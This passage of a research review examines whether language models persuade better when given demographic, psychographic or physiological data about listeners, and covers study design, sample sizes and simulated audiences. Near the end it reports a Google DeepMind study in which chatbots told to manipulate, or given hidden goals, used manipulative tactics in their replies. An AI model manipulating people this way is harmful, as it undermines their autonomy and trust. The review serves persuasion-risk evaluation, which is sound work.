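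Information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions, and 75% among models that had received their developers' own training. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, reports that a companion study in *Nature* also attributed chatbots' influence to large amounts of information rather than to tailored arguments.

The evidence that information causes the persuasion is good but incomplete. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the prompts rather than the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a chatbot sound more confident or expert. The correlation between claims and persuasion was also imprecise (0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99) because it was based on only eight strategies.

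False claims didn't seem to be the source of the advantage. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

A difference in information density could also explain why a tailored message wins or loses. It may win because a longer prompt led the model to include more reasons, or lose because the model replaced reasons with a style meant to appeal to the reader. The smartwatch advertisement that left out the watch's main uses may be an example of the second problem. Counting the claims in the tailored and generic versions would be an easy first check.

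### What the 81.2% compares

The best-known result in favour of tailoring with demographic data comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated online against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the set-ups, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. A computer picked one of 30 topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and told each participant which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after a ten-minute debate.

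The researchers then estimated the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side by the end of the debate. Their baseline was a debate between two people without personal data.

| Opponent | Personal data | Change in odds from baseline | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | No | Baseline | – |
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
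| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% figure therefore combines the effects of replacing a person with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 personal data. It is also an increase in odds, not probability, so it would raise a 50% chance of higher agreement to about 64%.

Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, which would turn an even chance into about 60%. The original article called this difference statistically significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) gives the correct value as P = 0.07, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The article now states that this comparison alone cannot establish an additional advantage from personalisation.

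The correction weakens the claim but does not reverse it. An increase of 48.7% is still the best estimate, and a gain near the top of the interval would be very large, but the data are also consistent with no gain. The article's abstract still leads with the 81.2% figure, which is easy to misread.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) correctly say in the introduction to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* that the 81.2% is relative to a human without personal data. But when they calculate how many participants they need, they describe it as an increase in the probability of persuasion "with personalization". Using 48.7% in the same formula would have reduced the expected effect by about a third.

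Their own experiment, with 835 Americans, cannot measure the effect of personalisation, because all of its AI-written messages used the reader's profile. But GPT-4's tailored texts changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did, so giving a model the reader's profile does not guarantee persuasion.

The debate format also makes Salvi and colleagues' results hard to compare with those of other experiments. Participants had to argue for a side they might not have believed in, and in every set-up except GPT-4 with personal data, opinions tended to move towards the side they had argued for. A persuasive opponent had to overcome that tendency as well as the participant's original opinion. No group skipped the debate, so the experiment shows which opponent did better but not how far any of them moved opinion compared with no persuasion.

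In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people (0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09). They did not compare tailored messages with generic ones. Only one of their 12 estimates involved personalisation, and it came from the debate study by Salvi and colleagues. Hölbling and colleagues list personalisation as an understudied subject.

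### Donations and replies to abuse

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested whether tailoring also affects what people do with money, since opinions are easy to change in a survey. The study divided Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. People and GPT-4.5 wrote short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Each participant saw six posts, one for each combination of author (human or model) and type of message (generic, tailored or mismatched), and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

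In the first study, with 658 participants, tailored posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, while mismatched posts reduced donations. In the second, with 642 participants, tailored posts raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, significantly more than the 11.1% for generic posts. Mismatched posts raised 11.0%, about the same as generic ones.

The second study is weaker evidence for tailoring by language models than it appears, because Caffier and colleagues reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first study. Only the human-written posts were new. They came from ordinary Americans, who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize, whereas the human writers in the first study were students and graduates trained in behavioural science. The published gain is an average over human and AI authors. It did not differ significantly between them, so it may apply to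 both, but GPT-4.5's tailoring had not improved between the studies.

Participants' ratings provide no sign that the model's tailoring helped. In the second study, they rated its generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness on average and its tailored posts 4.93. Its mismatched posts scored 4.55, so comparing the tailored posts with those alone would have made the tailoring look successful.

Language models can also be given what the listener has already written. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) tested 36 set-ups in which a version of Llama 2 wrote replies to toxic comments in political forums on Reddit. Giving the model the preceding conversation and some of the commenter's earlier posts improved crowd-workers' ratings of the replies, but several other ways of adding context lowered them.

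Those ratings came from onlookers rather than the people whose comments the model was answering. Cima and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which replies adapted to a hateful post increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts. Onlookers' approval of a reply may be a poor guide to whether it will change the behaviour of the person it answers.

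### Reading the listener's body

A person's reactions change during a conversation, unlike their demographics and old posts. *Sensed but Not Told*, a November 2026 study, tested whether a chatbot could use those reactions. Twenty-four people wore virtual reality headsets with sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the person had chosen from a list. In two of the conversations, the model received summaries of the sensor readings and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. In the other two, it received neither.

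The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation. In the first two conversations, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the readings. Across all four conversations, they moved 0.57 points further towards its position when it had the readings (interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved at least one point towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without.

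The 0.57-point advantage for heart rate and pupil size is nearly a tenth of the range of a scale from 1 to 7. This is surprisingly large, roughly 20 times the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found from giving a model people's opinions and demographics.

The readings may not have caused the effect, because the researchers switched them on and off together with the instructions, and the instructions alone could have changed how the chatbot argued. With both, 68% of its replies contained a question, compared with 92% with neither, and the conversations were slightly shorter. People may have responded to a more assertive chatbot that did not understand their feelings any better.

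A preliminary test gives some reason to think that the readings affected the model's style. Four judges compared responses written with the readings alone, the instructions alone, both or neither. They saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both, but in only 15.1% when it had the instructions alone and 2.8% when it had the readings alone. This shows that the combination changed the messages, but it doesn't show that the changes suited the listener. Giving the model another person's readings with the same instructions would test that, because only the match between the readings and the listener would change.

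The sample was also very small, and each person discussed different topics with and without sensing. The study is weak evidence that a smartwatch would make a chatbot much more persuasive, but it is a good reason to run a larger experiment.

### What could reconcile the results

The studies' results differ much less when the comparison is between the same model with and without data about the listener. A true gain of around half a point would fit the pooled estimate by Hackenburg and colleagues and fall inside the interval from Hackenburg and Margetts. It would be too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect, and it would probably be compatible with the wide interval from Salvi and colleagues. The headset study's best estimate is far larger, but the lower end of its interval is 0.06 points, or one hundredth of the scale's range.

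The gain in the second donation study could come from having participants choose between charities. Six charities competed for the same 10 cents, so a slight preference for one post could take money away from the others. In opinion experiments, people usually hear from one persuader about one issue. Tailoring could therefore matter more for choosing between similar products or charities than for changing someone's mind about NATO.

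Generic messages from language models may also leave little for tailoring to improve. A model can produce a dozen relevant facts about almost any policy, including several that a particular listener will care about. Tailoring would help it choose among those facts, but a conversation has space for many of them, and the listener can ask about the rest. If this is right, a profile should be more useful when space is short, as in a one-line advertisement. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

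An average over hundreds of issues can hide larger gains from targeting on some of them. Raising the pension age affects people of 30 and 64 very differently, so a good argument for one may be irrelevant to the other, whereas sanctions on China affect most Americans in much the same way. In Tappin and colleagues' earlier experiment with video advertisements, the benefit of targeting appeared mainly for one of the two policies. The 707 issues that Hackenburg and colleagues used would be a good place to look for such differences, though with so many issues, some would show large gains by chance.

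The gain may also be larger or smaller with current models. The messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's study date from July 2023, and even the newest models in the large UK experiments, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, are now well behind the best available.

None of these experiments gave a model a measured profile of someone's values or lifestyle, so the gain of 0.43 points is not an estimate for psychographic segments, though it suggests a baseline for such profiles to improve on. In the UK experiments, the personalised models already had people's opinions on the exact issue and their reasons, in their own words. A label such as "Believer" or "Achiever" would need to add useful information missing from those reasons.

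## How to measure a gain from tailoring, and how many people it takes

It would be fairly easy to design an experiment that tests whether tailoring to psychographic segments makes a language model more persuasive, but recruiting enough people could be much harder. The gains from other kinds of personal data have mostly been small, and smaller gains take more people to detect.

### An experiment with four groups

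Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model persuades people better when it knows their VALS type. The experiment could go like this:

1. The evaluator tests several generic messages on one sample and keeps the best.
2. The evaluator publishes a prediction, such as a gain of at least 1 point from tailoring, and the analysis that will test it.
3. New participants answer the VALS questionnaire and rate their opinion on the issue.
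4. Within each segment, a computer assigns people at random to one of four groups. The control group reads nothing persuasive, and the others read the best generic message, a message for their own segment or a message for a different segment.
5. Everyone rates their opinion again.

The tailoring gain is the difference between the tailored and generic groups. The mismatched group shows whether that gain depends on the match between message and reader. The prompts should be identical apart from the profile, so that other differences in wording can't produce a gain.

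Hackenburg and Margetts used these four groups, with 10% of participants in the control group, 16% in the generic group, 10% in the mismatched group and 64% in the tailored group. The tailored group was so large because they divided it again by how many facts GPT-4 received. But the smaller of the generic and tailored groups limits how precisely the tailoring gain can be estimated. Splitting the same people equally between those two groups would have made the standard error (the typical size of the random error in an estimate) a fifth smaller. Unequal groups can be useful when opinions vary more in one group than another, as *Sample size planning for conditional counterfactual mean estimation* (2024) points out, because putting extra people in the more variable group reduces the noise where it is greatest.

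Publishing the prediction first stops the evaluator from later choosing the issue, outcome or segment with the most favorable result. The evaluator can still change the analysis, but readers can see what changed. Hackenburg and Margetts, for example, disclosed that they had added party, ideology and political knowledge to their analysis to make it slightly more precise.

### When to ask about values

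Asking about values after a message is a mistake, as with the questions about risk in the Google DeepMind study, because the message may change the answers. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that adjusting for anything the treatment could have affected, or using it to decide whom to exclude, can distort the estimated effect. For example, an evaluator who drops people for failing an attention check after the message may lose different kinds of people from each group.

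Asking beforehand can also distort the result, because someone who has just answered 30 questions about family and tradition may respond unusually well or badly to an appeal to tradition. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the dilemma with a Kenyan experiment on politicians' speeches about land. Asking people how secure they felt in owning their land could change how they heard the speech, and hearing the speech could change how secure they felt. The original researchers randomly assigned participants to answer the question before or after the speech.

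Blackwell and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, an evaluator who asks the questions before the treatment can learn nothing about how effects would differ between groups if nobody had been asked. This is a worst case, since it allows for one question turning all of a candidate's supporters into opponents and vice versa. They also cite experiments in which it made little difference whether people answered such questions just before the treatment or in an earlier survey. An evaluator could reasonably give the questionnaire a few weeks before the treatment, accept that some people won't come back, and randomise the timing for a small part of the sample to check whether it affects the results.

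### A study without a generic group

An October 2026 experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues illustrates what an evaluation loses without a generic group. They tested which stages of training make a model persuasive. Their 835 participants read texts on ten issues, such as whether the US should keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after each text. A control group read one sentence stating the position. The other four groups read arguments by GPT-4 or by one of three versions of a small Llama model. The first version was trained on conspiracy websites, the second also on persuasive arguments, and the third on both and then on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments.

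All four models received the same kind of profile, so the training stages could be compared fairly. Each profile included the participant's demographics, political orientation and a value they considered important, described in their own words. Training on persuasive arguments raised the average change in attitude from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, and the final stage added almost nothing.

The experiment can't isolate the profile's effect. GPT-4's texts did no better than the control sentence, but without the profile they might have done better or just as badly. This is unfortunate, because few persuasion experiments have given a model any information about people's values.

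Adding one generic group of the same size would have helped Dalmiere and colleagues only a little. With about 175 people per group, the smallest tailoring gain they could have reliably detected for their most persuasive model was about 0.07, more than half of the 0.13 by which that model beat the control sentence. They did not register their plan in advance, and although they say they settled it before collecting data, readers can't verify this.

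### The sample size formula

The number of people an evaluator needs in each of two groups is approximately

n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of people per group. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of opinions within a group, a measure of how much people's opinions differ. δ (delta) is the smallest gain the evaluator wants to be able to detect, in the same units as σ.

The 15.7 comes from two conventional choices, 5% significance and 80% power. An experiment then has a 5% chance of finding a "significant" difference when the true difference is zero, and an 80% chance when the true difference is δ. According to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, 80% power requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. The standard error of the difference between two groups is σ × √(2/n). Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving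 for n gives n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ², or about 15.7 × σ²/δ². *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) derives the minimum sample from the same quantities.

If σ is 25 points on a 0–100 scale, detecting a 3-point gain takes about 1,100 people per group, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 9,800. Detecting a gain of 0.43 points, the average Hackenburg and colleagues found when they gave models personal data, takes about 53,000. Because δ is squared, a gain a third as large takes nine times as many people.

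The 25-point figure is an assumption, but a realistic one. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six political experiments on 13,163 Americans. In the three that compared separate groups of people, the unexplained spread in opinion was equivalent to 25 to 30 points.

### Using people's earlier opinions

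Adjusting for people's opinions before the experiment multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between their opinions before and after it. With a correlation of 0.8, the evaluator needs 36% as many people.

Jordan and colleagues found similar savings. In their three between-group experiments, asking for opinions both before and after the treatment reduced standard errors by 31% to 48%, so the same precision would require only 27% to 48% as many people.

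Asking twice may, however, make people less willing to change their answers. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found no general sign of this in six experiments. Jordan and colleagues later used a much larger sample and found that asking twice shrank the measured effects by about 20% on average. If it shrinks a 1-point tailoring gain to 0.8 points, the evaluator needs 56% more people to detect it. But if the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, asking twice still takes over 40% fewer people than asking once, so Jordan and colleagues are right to recommend it in most cases. The true gain may be somewhat larger than the one measured when people are asked twice.

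The table gives the total number of people in the generic and tailored groups. The control and mismatched groups would need additional people. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.8 and ignores the shrinkage.

| What the evaluator wants to detect | Final opinion only | Adjusted for earlier opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall gain of 3 points | 2,200 | 800 |
| Overall gain of 1 point | 19,600 | 7,100 |
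| Overall gain of 0.43 points | 106,000 | 38,000 |
| Gain of 1 point in each of eight segments, tested separately | 157,000 | 57,000 |
| Difference of 1 point in gain between two equal segments | 78,500 | 28,000 |
| Difference of half a point in gain between two equal segments | 314,000 | 113,000 |

### Why segments need so many people

Testing for a 1-point gain separately in eight segments means running the same experiment eight times with 19,600 people each time, or about 157,000 people in total. Each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, so if all eight gains are real, the chance of detecting every one is only about 17%.

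Comparing the gains in two segments also takes many people, because the evaluator estimates each gain from half of the sample and then subtracts one noisy estimate from the other. This doubles the standard error, so detecting a 1-point difference in gain between two segments takes four times as many people as detecting a 1-point gain overall.

Differences between segments are also often smaller than the average effect. If tailoring gains 1.25 points among Believers and 0.75 among Achievers, the average gain is 1 point but the difference is only half a point. By the blog post's calculation, detecting that difference takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average gain. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average gain would have about a 10% chance of detecting the difference. If it did, the estimate would probably be far too large, because only an exaggerated estimate could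 reach significance in such a small sample. The post calculates that significant estimates average more than three times the true difference.

The ratio of 16 depends on that assumption about the size of the difference. If tailoring gains 2 points among Believers and nothing among Achievers, the difference is twice the average gain, and the same 19,600 people are enough to detect either one. Supporters of psychographic segments could reasonably expect differences like this, because they argue that the right appeal depends on the segment. But an evaluator who predicts such a large difference should publish the prediction, and the reason for it, before the experiment.

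The largest existing experiments are close to the necessary size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the gain from personal data with a standard error of about 0.11, which is precise enough to reliably detect an overall gain of 0.3 points, or a difference of 0.6 points between two equal halves of their sample. Researchers could therefore look for large differences between a few segments at little extra cost by adding a short values questionnaire to a future experiment of that size. Detecting small differences between eight segments would require a much larger study.

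### People in the wrong segment

These calculations assume that everyone is in the right segment. If tailoring gains 2 points among people in the right segment and loses 1 point among the rest, a questionnaire that classifies 70% of people correctly will produce an average gain of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 points. Detecting that gain takes about 8,100 people per group, compared with 2,500 for a 2-point gain. The 70% figure may be too high, because many people would change segment if they retook some lifestyle questionnaires. A chatbot with better information about people than the questionnaire provides might still gain close to 2 points.

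Misclassifying people also makes segments look more alike than they are. Suppose a message moves one of two equal-sized segments 5 points further than the other, and the questionnaire classifies 70% of each correctly. Each measured segment is a mixture of the two real ones, so the measured difference is only 2 points. The evaluator would need more than six times as many people to detect that as to detect a 5-point difference. A finding that two VALS types respond alike could therefore mean that lifestyle doesn't matter, or that the questionnaire puts too many people in the wrong type.

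### False findings from many comparisons

If tailoring has no effect in any of eight segments, an evaluator who tests each segment at the 5% level still has a 34% chance of finding at least one significant result. Repeating the tests on five issues raises that chance to 87%.

A simple remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With eight segments, the threshold for each test is 0.625%, which brings the overall chance of a false finding back to about 5%. But the stricter threshold requires about 63% more people, or 256,000 instead of 157,000.

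Researchers can also run a single test of whether the gains differ between segments, and interpret individual segments only if they do. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) describes this approach for surveys in which people choose between options with randomly varied features. The researcher compares a statistical model in which effects are the same for everyone with one in which they vary by subgroup. This reduces the temptation to explain every odd result, but the test also needs a large sample.

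A subtler mistake is to find a significant gain in one segment but not in another and conclude that the segments differ. Suppose the gain is 1.5 points among Achievers and 0.9 among Believers, each with a standard error of 0.7. Only the first gain is significant, but the difference between them is 0.6 points with a standard error of about 1, so chance could easily explain it. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, suggests that this mistake may help explain why so many small studies report differences between groups, and that an even more common cause may be researchers trying one way of dividing people after another until something is significant.

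### Choosing the best message without flattering it

Chance also affects which message scores highest. Suppose an evaluator tests ten generic messages on 500 people each, and all ten have a true effect of 6 points. With a standard deviation of 25, the highest-scoring message will seem to have an effect of about 7.7 points. An evaluator who used that score as the generic baseline would underestimate the gain from tailoring.

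Choosing a different message for each segment creates a larger error in the other direction. If the evaluator divides the same people into eight equal segments, only about 63 people in each segment see each message, and the best score in a segment averages about 10.9 points. Tailoring then appears to add roughly 3 points, even though every message works equally well on everyone.

The remedy is to choose messages with one set of people and measure their effects on another, as Tappin and colleagues did with video advertisements. Researchers with only one sample can split it into parts and make the choices for each part using data from the other parts. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method, called cross-fitting, to estimate how persuasive a chatbot would be with the best combination of model, training, instructions and personal data. A statistical model predicted each conversation's persuasive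 effect using conversations from the other parts of the data. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions had a measured effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4.

### Borrowing information and searching for segments

Multilevel models reduce the noise in segment estimates by using data from all the segments. They move each segment's estimate towards the overall average, and they move noisier estimates further. Suppose the average gain is 0.5 points and one segment shows a gain of 3, with a standard error of 1. If true gains have a standard deviation of 0.5 across segments, the model would move that segment's estimate four-fifths of the way to the average, to 1 point. This makes the evaluator less likely to mistake noise for a real difference, but also less likely to detect a segment that is truly unusual. With only eight segments, it is hard to estimate how much true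 gains vary, so the results depend partly on the evaluator's assumptions.

The same models can account for differences between issues. In the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, the average change ranged from 0.22 on statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico to 0.02 on whether social media makes people stupid. The researchers averaged each person's changes over all ten issues, but acknowledge that a multilevel analysis might have suited the data better.

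An evaluator could also derive the segments from the data. A causal tree repeatedly splits people by whichever trait best separates those who respond strongly to a treatment from those who don't. It might first divide them at age 50, then divide the older group by prior opinion. A causal forest averages many such trees, which makes its predictions less dependent on a few participants.

These searches can miss that effects differ at all, or detect a difference but identify the wrong people. *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Quantile Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2018) measures these two failures separately when it compares methods. The second failure is a particular problem in a persuasion evaluation, because a developer might design protections for a group that doesn't need them.

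A search tries many possible groups, so the evaluator should run it on half of the participants and measure the gains on the other half. This would also be a good way to test VALS. The evaluator could run the search with only ordinary traits, such as age, education and prior opinion, then run it again with each person's VALS type added. If the second search predicted the gains in the held-out half no better than the first, VALS would have added nothing useful.

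## Simulated audiences built from segment profiles

Testing tailoring separately in eight segments could take more than 150,000 people. A language model could simulate that many segment members quickly and cheaply, with no need to recruit, pay or debrief anyone. But simulated people are useful only if they respond to messages as real people do, and they can stand in for segments only if they also reproduce the differences between segments.

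### Questions written for nine kinds of consumer

Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, introduced ChoiceEval, probably the closest thing to a VALS-based test of language models. It measures which brands and places a model recommends, in five steps:

1. The researchers define nine clusters of users, drawing on VALS and Plummer's work on lifestyle segmentation. The clusters are performance and quality, budget-conscious, innovation and technology, health and wellness, ethical and environmental, convenience, experience and lifestyle, novice versus expert, and cultural and social influences.
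2. GPT-4o adapts each cluster to a topic. For airlines, the performance and quality cluster became frequent flyers and people looking for premium service.
3. GPT-4o writes 23 questions that people in each adapted cluster might ask while choosing. Ten topics and nine clusters give 2,070 questions, which the researchers check by hand.
4. The model under test answers each question in a new chat, with no description of the user.
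5. GPT-4o extracts the top five recommendations from each answer five times, and the researchers keep the five names that come up most often.

In March 2025, Rienecker and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each model's favourite brand or place appeared in 70% to 76% of its top-five lists, averaged over the topics. All three included Tesla in about nine out of ten answers about electric cars. Preferences were weaker for weekend trips, where the favourite city appeared in 28% to 51% of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini also strongly favoured American companies, universities and cities.

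The researchers conclude that these preferences persist whatever the user's cluster, but the pooled percentages don't quite establish this. DeepSeek included Tesla in 88.9% of its answers, but it would reach the same figure by including Tesla every time for eight clusters and never for the ninth. The evidence on geography is better because the researchers compared American with European and Asian recommendations within each cluster before averaging.

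ChoiceEval's clusters describe the concerns behind a question, so one person could ask a budget-conscious question about laptops and a performance question about running shoes. They are not the VALS types, and nobody sorted people into them. They are closer to the purchase-related groupings that Yankelovich preferred than to a typology of lifestyles. ChoiceEval has no listener whose opinion could change, so it doesn't measure persuasion. An evaluator could use its method to write realistic opening questions for a persuasion test, but would still need a person or a model to persuade.

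### Simulated doubles of real people

A direct way to check a simulated audience is to simulate each member of a real one. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They had 391 people in the UK rate their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments about it and rate it again. Participants did this for universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Six models then simulated each participant from their demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and initial opinion.

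Five of the six models got the average final opinion about right, with no clear bias. For individuals, the typical error ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3. The simulated participants changed their opinions more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. This is a serious problem for evaluators looking for a susceptible minority, because the simulation removes the rare large shifts they need to detect.

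The simulations depended heavily on people's real initial opinions. When the models had to predict these from demographics and personality, all six got both the initial and the final opinions wrong. Pohl and colleagues also tested three models with the initial opinions but without the demographic and personality data, and removing that data made no consistent difference. A segment label alone would therefore be a poor basis for a simulated audience, at least on topics like these.

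The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. The average correlation between a participant's ranking of the three comments and their double's ranking was between −0.04 and 0.02. Real participants often disagreed about which comment was best, while a model tended to rank the same ones highly whichever person it was playing. An evaluator who wants to know whether different people need different messages would learn little from such an audience.

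Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found slightly better but still weak agreement. They used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite challenges and mark any reply that changes their view. Only one reply in each pair had been marked. Eight models played the original poster and judged each reply separately. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best model, GPT-5.5, was also one of the newest.

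Some of these errors may not come from the models, since a poster may never have read an unsuccessful reply. But models also favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, while people responded better to replies that introduced new material. Models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so polling several models would not remove the bias.

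### Right direction, wrong size

Simulations look better when they predict average effects across many experiments. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) describes work by Ashokkumar and colleagues, who used a model to forecast 469 effects from 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects but were systematically too large.

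Several other comparisons show the same exaggeration. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) repeated an experiment in which people read news-style arguments about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), researchers had people and chatbots with opposing views talk to each other and measured how much each side's views changed. These chatbots were not playing members of a segment, but they changed their positions readily, which is a reason for caution about using chatbots as listeners.

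In Google DeepMind's manipulation study, Akbulut and colleagues also simulated conversations by having a language model play the participant in the public policy experiment. Each simulated participant had high or low expertise and high or low resistance to the chatbot's arguments. The researchers then counted manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies, as they had in the conversations with people.

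| What the researchers measured | Real people | Simulated people or chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average effect of a news-style argument on its own topic, in standard deviations | 0.10 | 0.64 with demographic personas (Qwen model) |
| Movement in a conversation, on a five-point scale | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| Replies with manipulative tactics, when told to use them | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Replies with manipulative tactics, when given only a hidden goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |

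The DeepMind figures describe the persuader rather than the audience, so they show that a simulated listener can change the behaviour an evaluation is trying to measure. The team thinks the simulated participants probably behaved differently from human ones in conversation, and the more aggressive instructions it allowed only in simulation may also have contributed. In both settings, though, telling the chatbot to manipulate raised its use of these tactics about threefold. The simulation was useful for comparing the two instructions but not for estimating how often people would encounter manipulation.

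In the news experiment, simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the human ones, even though they were more than six times too large. This is compatible with the simulated doubles' failure to rank Reddit comments because the tasks differ. The correlation covers every combination of argument and outcome, and it is fairly easy to predict that an argument about crime will affect opinions about crime more than opinions about health care. Choosing the best of three reasonable comments on the same topic is much harder and closer to what a test of tailoring requires.

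Better personas reduce the exaggeration without removing it. The method proposed in the same paper lowered the average effect from 0.64 to between 0.39 and 0.48 standard deviations. With another model, Gemma, the effect fell from 0.45 to 0.31. An evaluator therefore can't divide every simulated effect by the same correction factor, because the right factor depends on the model and on the method used to simulate the audience.

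### Realistic answers can give the wrong effect

Developers may check a simulated segment by comparing its survey answers with those of real members. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this is enough. They used a climate experiment that tested 11 interventions, such as telling people about the scientific consensus, on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three models predicted each person's beliefs, support for policies and environmental action.

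The models predicted individual answers nearly as accurately as simple regressions did, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. If a simulation overstates everyone's support by 10 points, the errors cancel out when the evaluator compares the groups, but a much smaller error in only one group shifts the estimated effect by its full amount.

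This study's best evidence on subgroups comes from countries. The realism of a country's simulated answers correlated only weakly (0.10) with the accuracy of its simulated effects. With GPT-4o-mini, three countries ranked in the top ten on both measures, when chance alone would give one or two. A developer who showed that simulated Achievers answer a values questionnaire like real Achievers would therefore have little evidence that they respond to persuasion like real ones.

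The prompt that produced the most realistic answers increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine comparisons. A prompt that asked the models to reason from a person's values and norms reduced the error in eight of nine, to between 5 and 6 points overall. This is mildly encouraging for psychographic simulation, but the same prompt made simulated people far too consistent. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.75 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations with this prompt.

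Li and Ji used small, older models, so current ones may estimate effects better, but a more basic problem may remain. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* cites evidence that an intervention can change the population a model implicitly simulates, even when the written personas stay the same. For example, a model that reads a message about organic farming might start simulating a more environmentally minded shopper. The treatment and control groups would then contain different kinds of people, which random assignment is meant to prevent.

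### Stereotypes on both sides of the conversation

Simulated audiences are especially weak tests of whether tailoring works. Suppose a model writes a message for Believers, whom VALS describes as traditional and loyal to familiar brands, and fills it with references to tradition. A second model then plays a Believer, using the same description, and chooses this message over a generic one. This shows that the two models associate Believers with the same things, but not that the message would be more persuasive to people whom the questionnaire classifies as Believers.

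A real person classified as a Believer may be only slightly more traditional than average, may belong in another segment, or may choose a phone for reasons unrelated to the segment, such as its camera. Simulated Believers can lack this variety. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites research in which simulations exaggerated the stereotypical traits of social groups and understated the differences within them. It also cites a study in which simulated populations drifted further from real outcomes as a model generated more attributes for each persona. Adding detail to a segment profile could therefore make a simulated audience less accurate, even if the audience seems more vivid.

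Even if the stereotypes are partly right, a simulated audience could distort the gain from tailoring by exaggerating them. If Believers respond somewhat better to tradition, the simulation will correctly favour that appeal, but it may overstate the difference. Suppose instead that both messages actually move Believers by 2 points, while the simulation shows 10 for the generic message and 14 for the tailored one. An evaluator who knew that simulated effects were usually five times too large would correct these to 2 and 2.8. The corrected results would still show a gain of 0.8 points when the true gain is zero. That error is nearly twice the gain Hackenburg and colleagues found from using real personal data.

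In the study by Pohl and colleagues, agreeableness predicted how far Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 changed their simulated opinions, but not how far the real participants changed theirs. The researchers screened many traits with a loose threshold, so one or two of these results could be due to chance. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the models treated "agreeable" as an instruction to agree.

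Sometimes the instructions state explicitly how easily a simulated participant is persuaded. Google DeepMind gave one of its simulated participants "a tendency to accept [the chatbot's] advice". This is a reasonable way to get varied conversations for counting persuasion tactics, but it would be useless for finding out who is easy to persuade.

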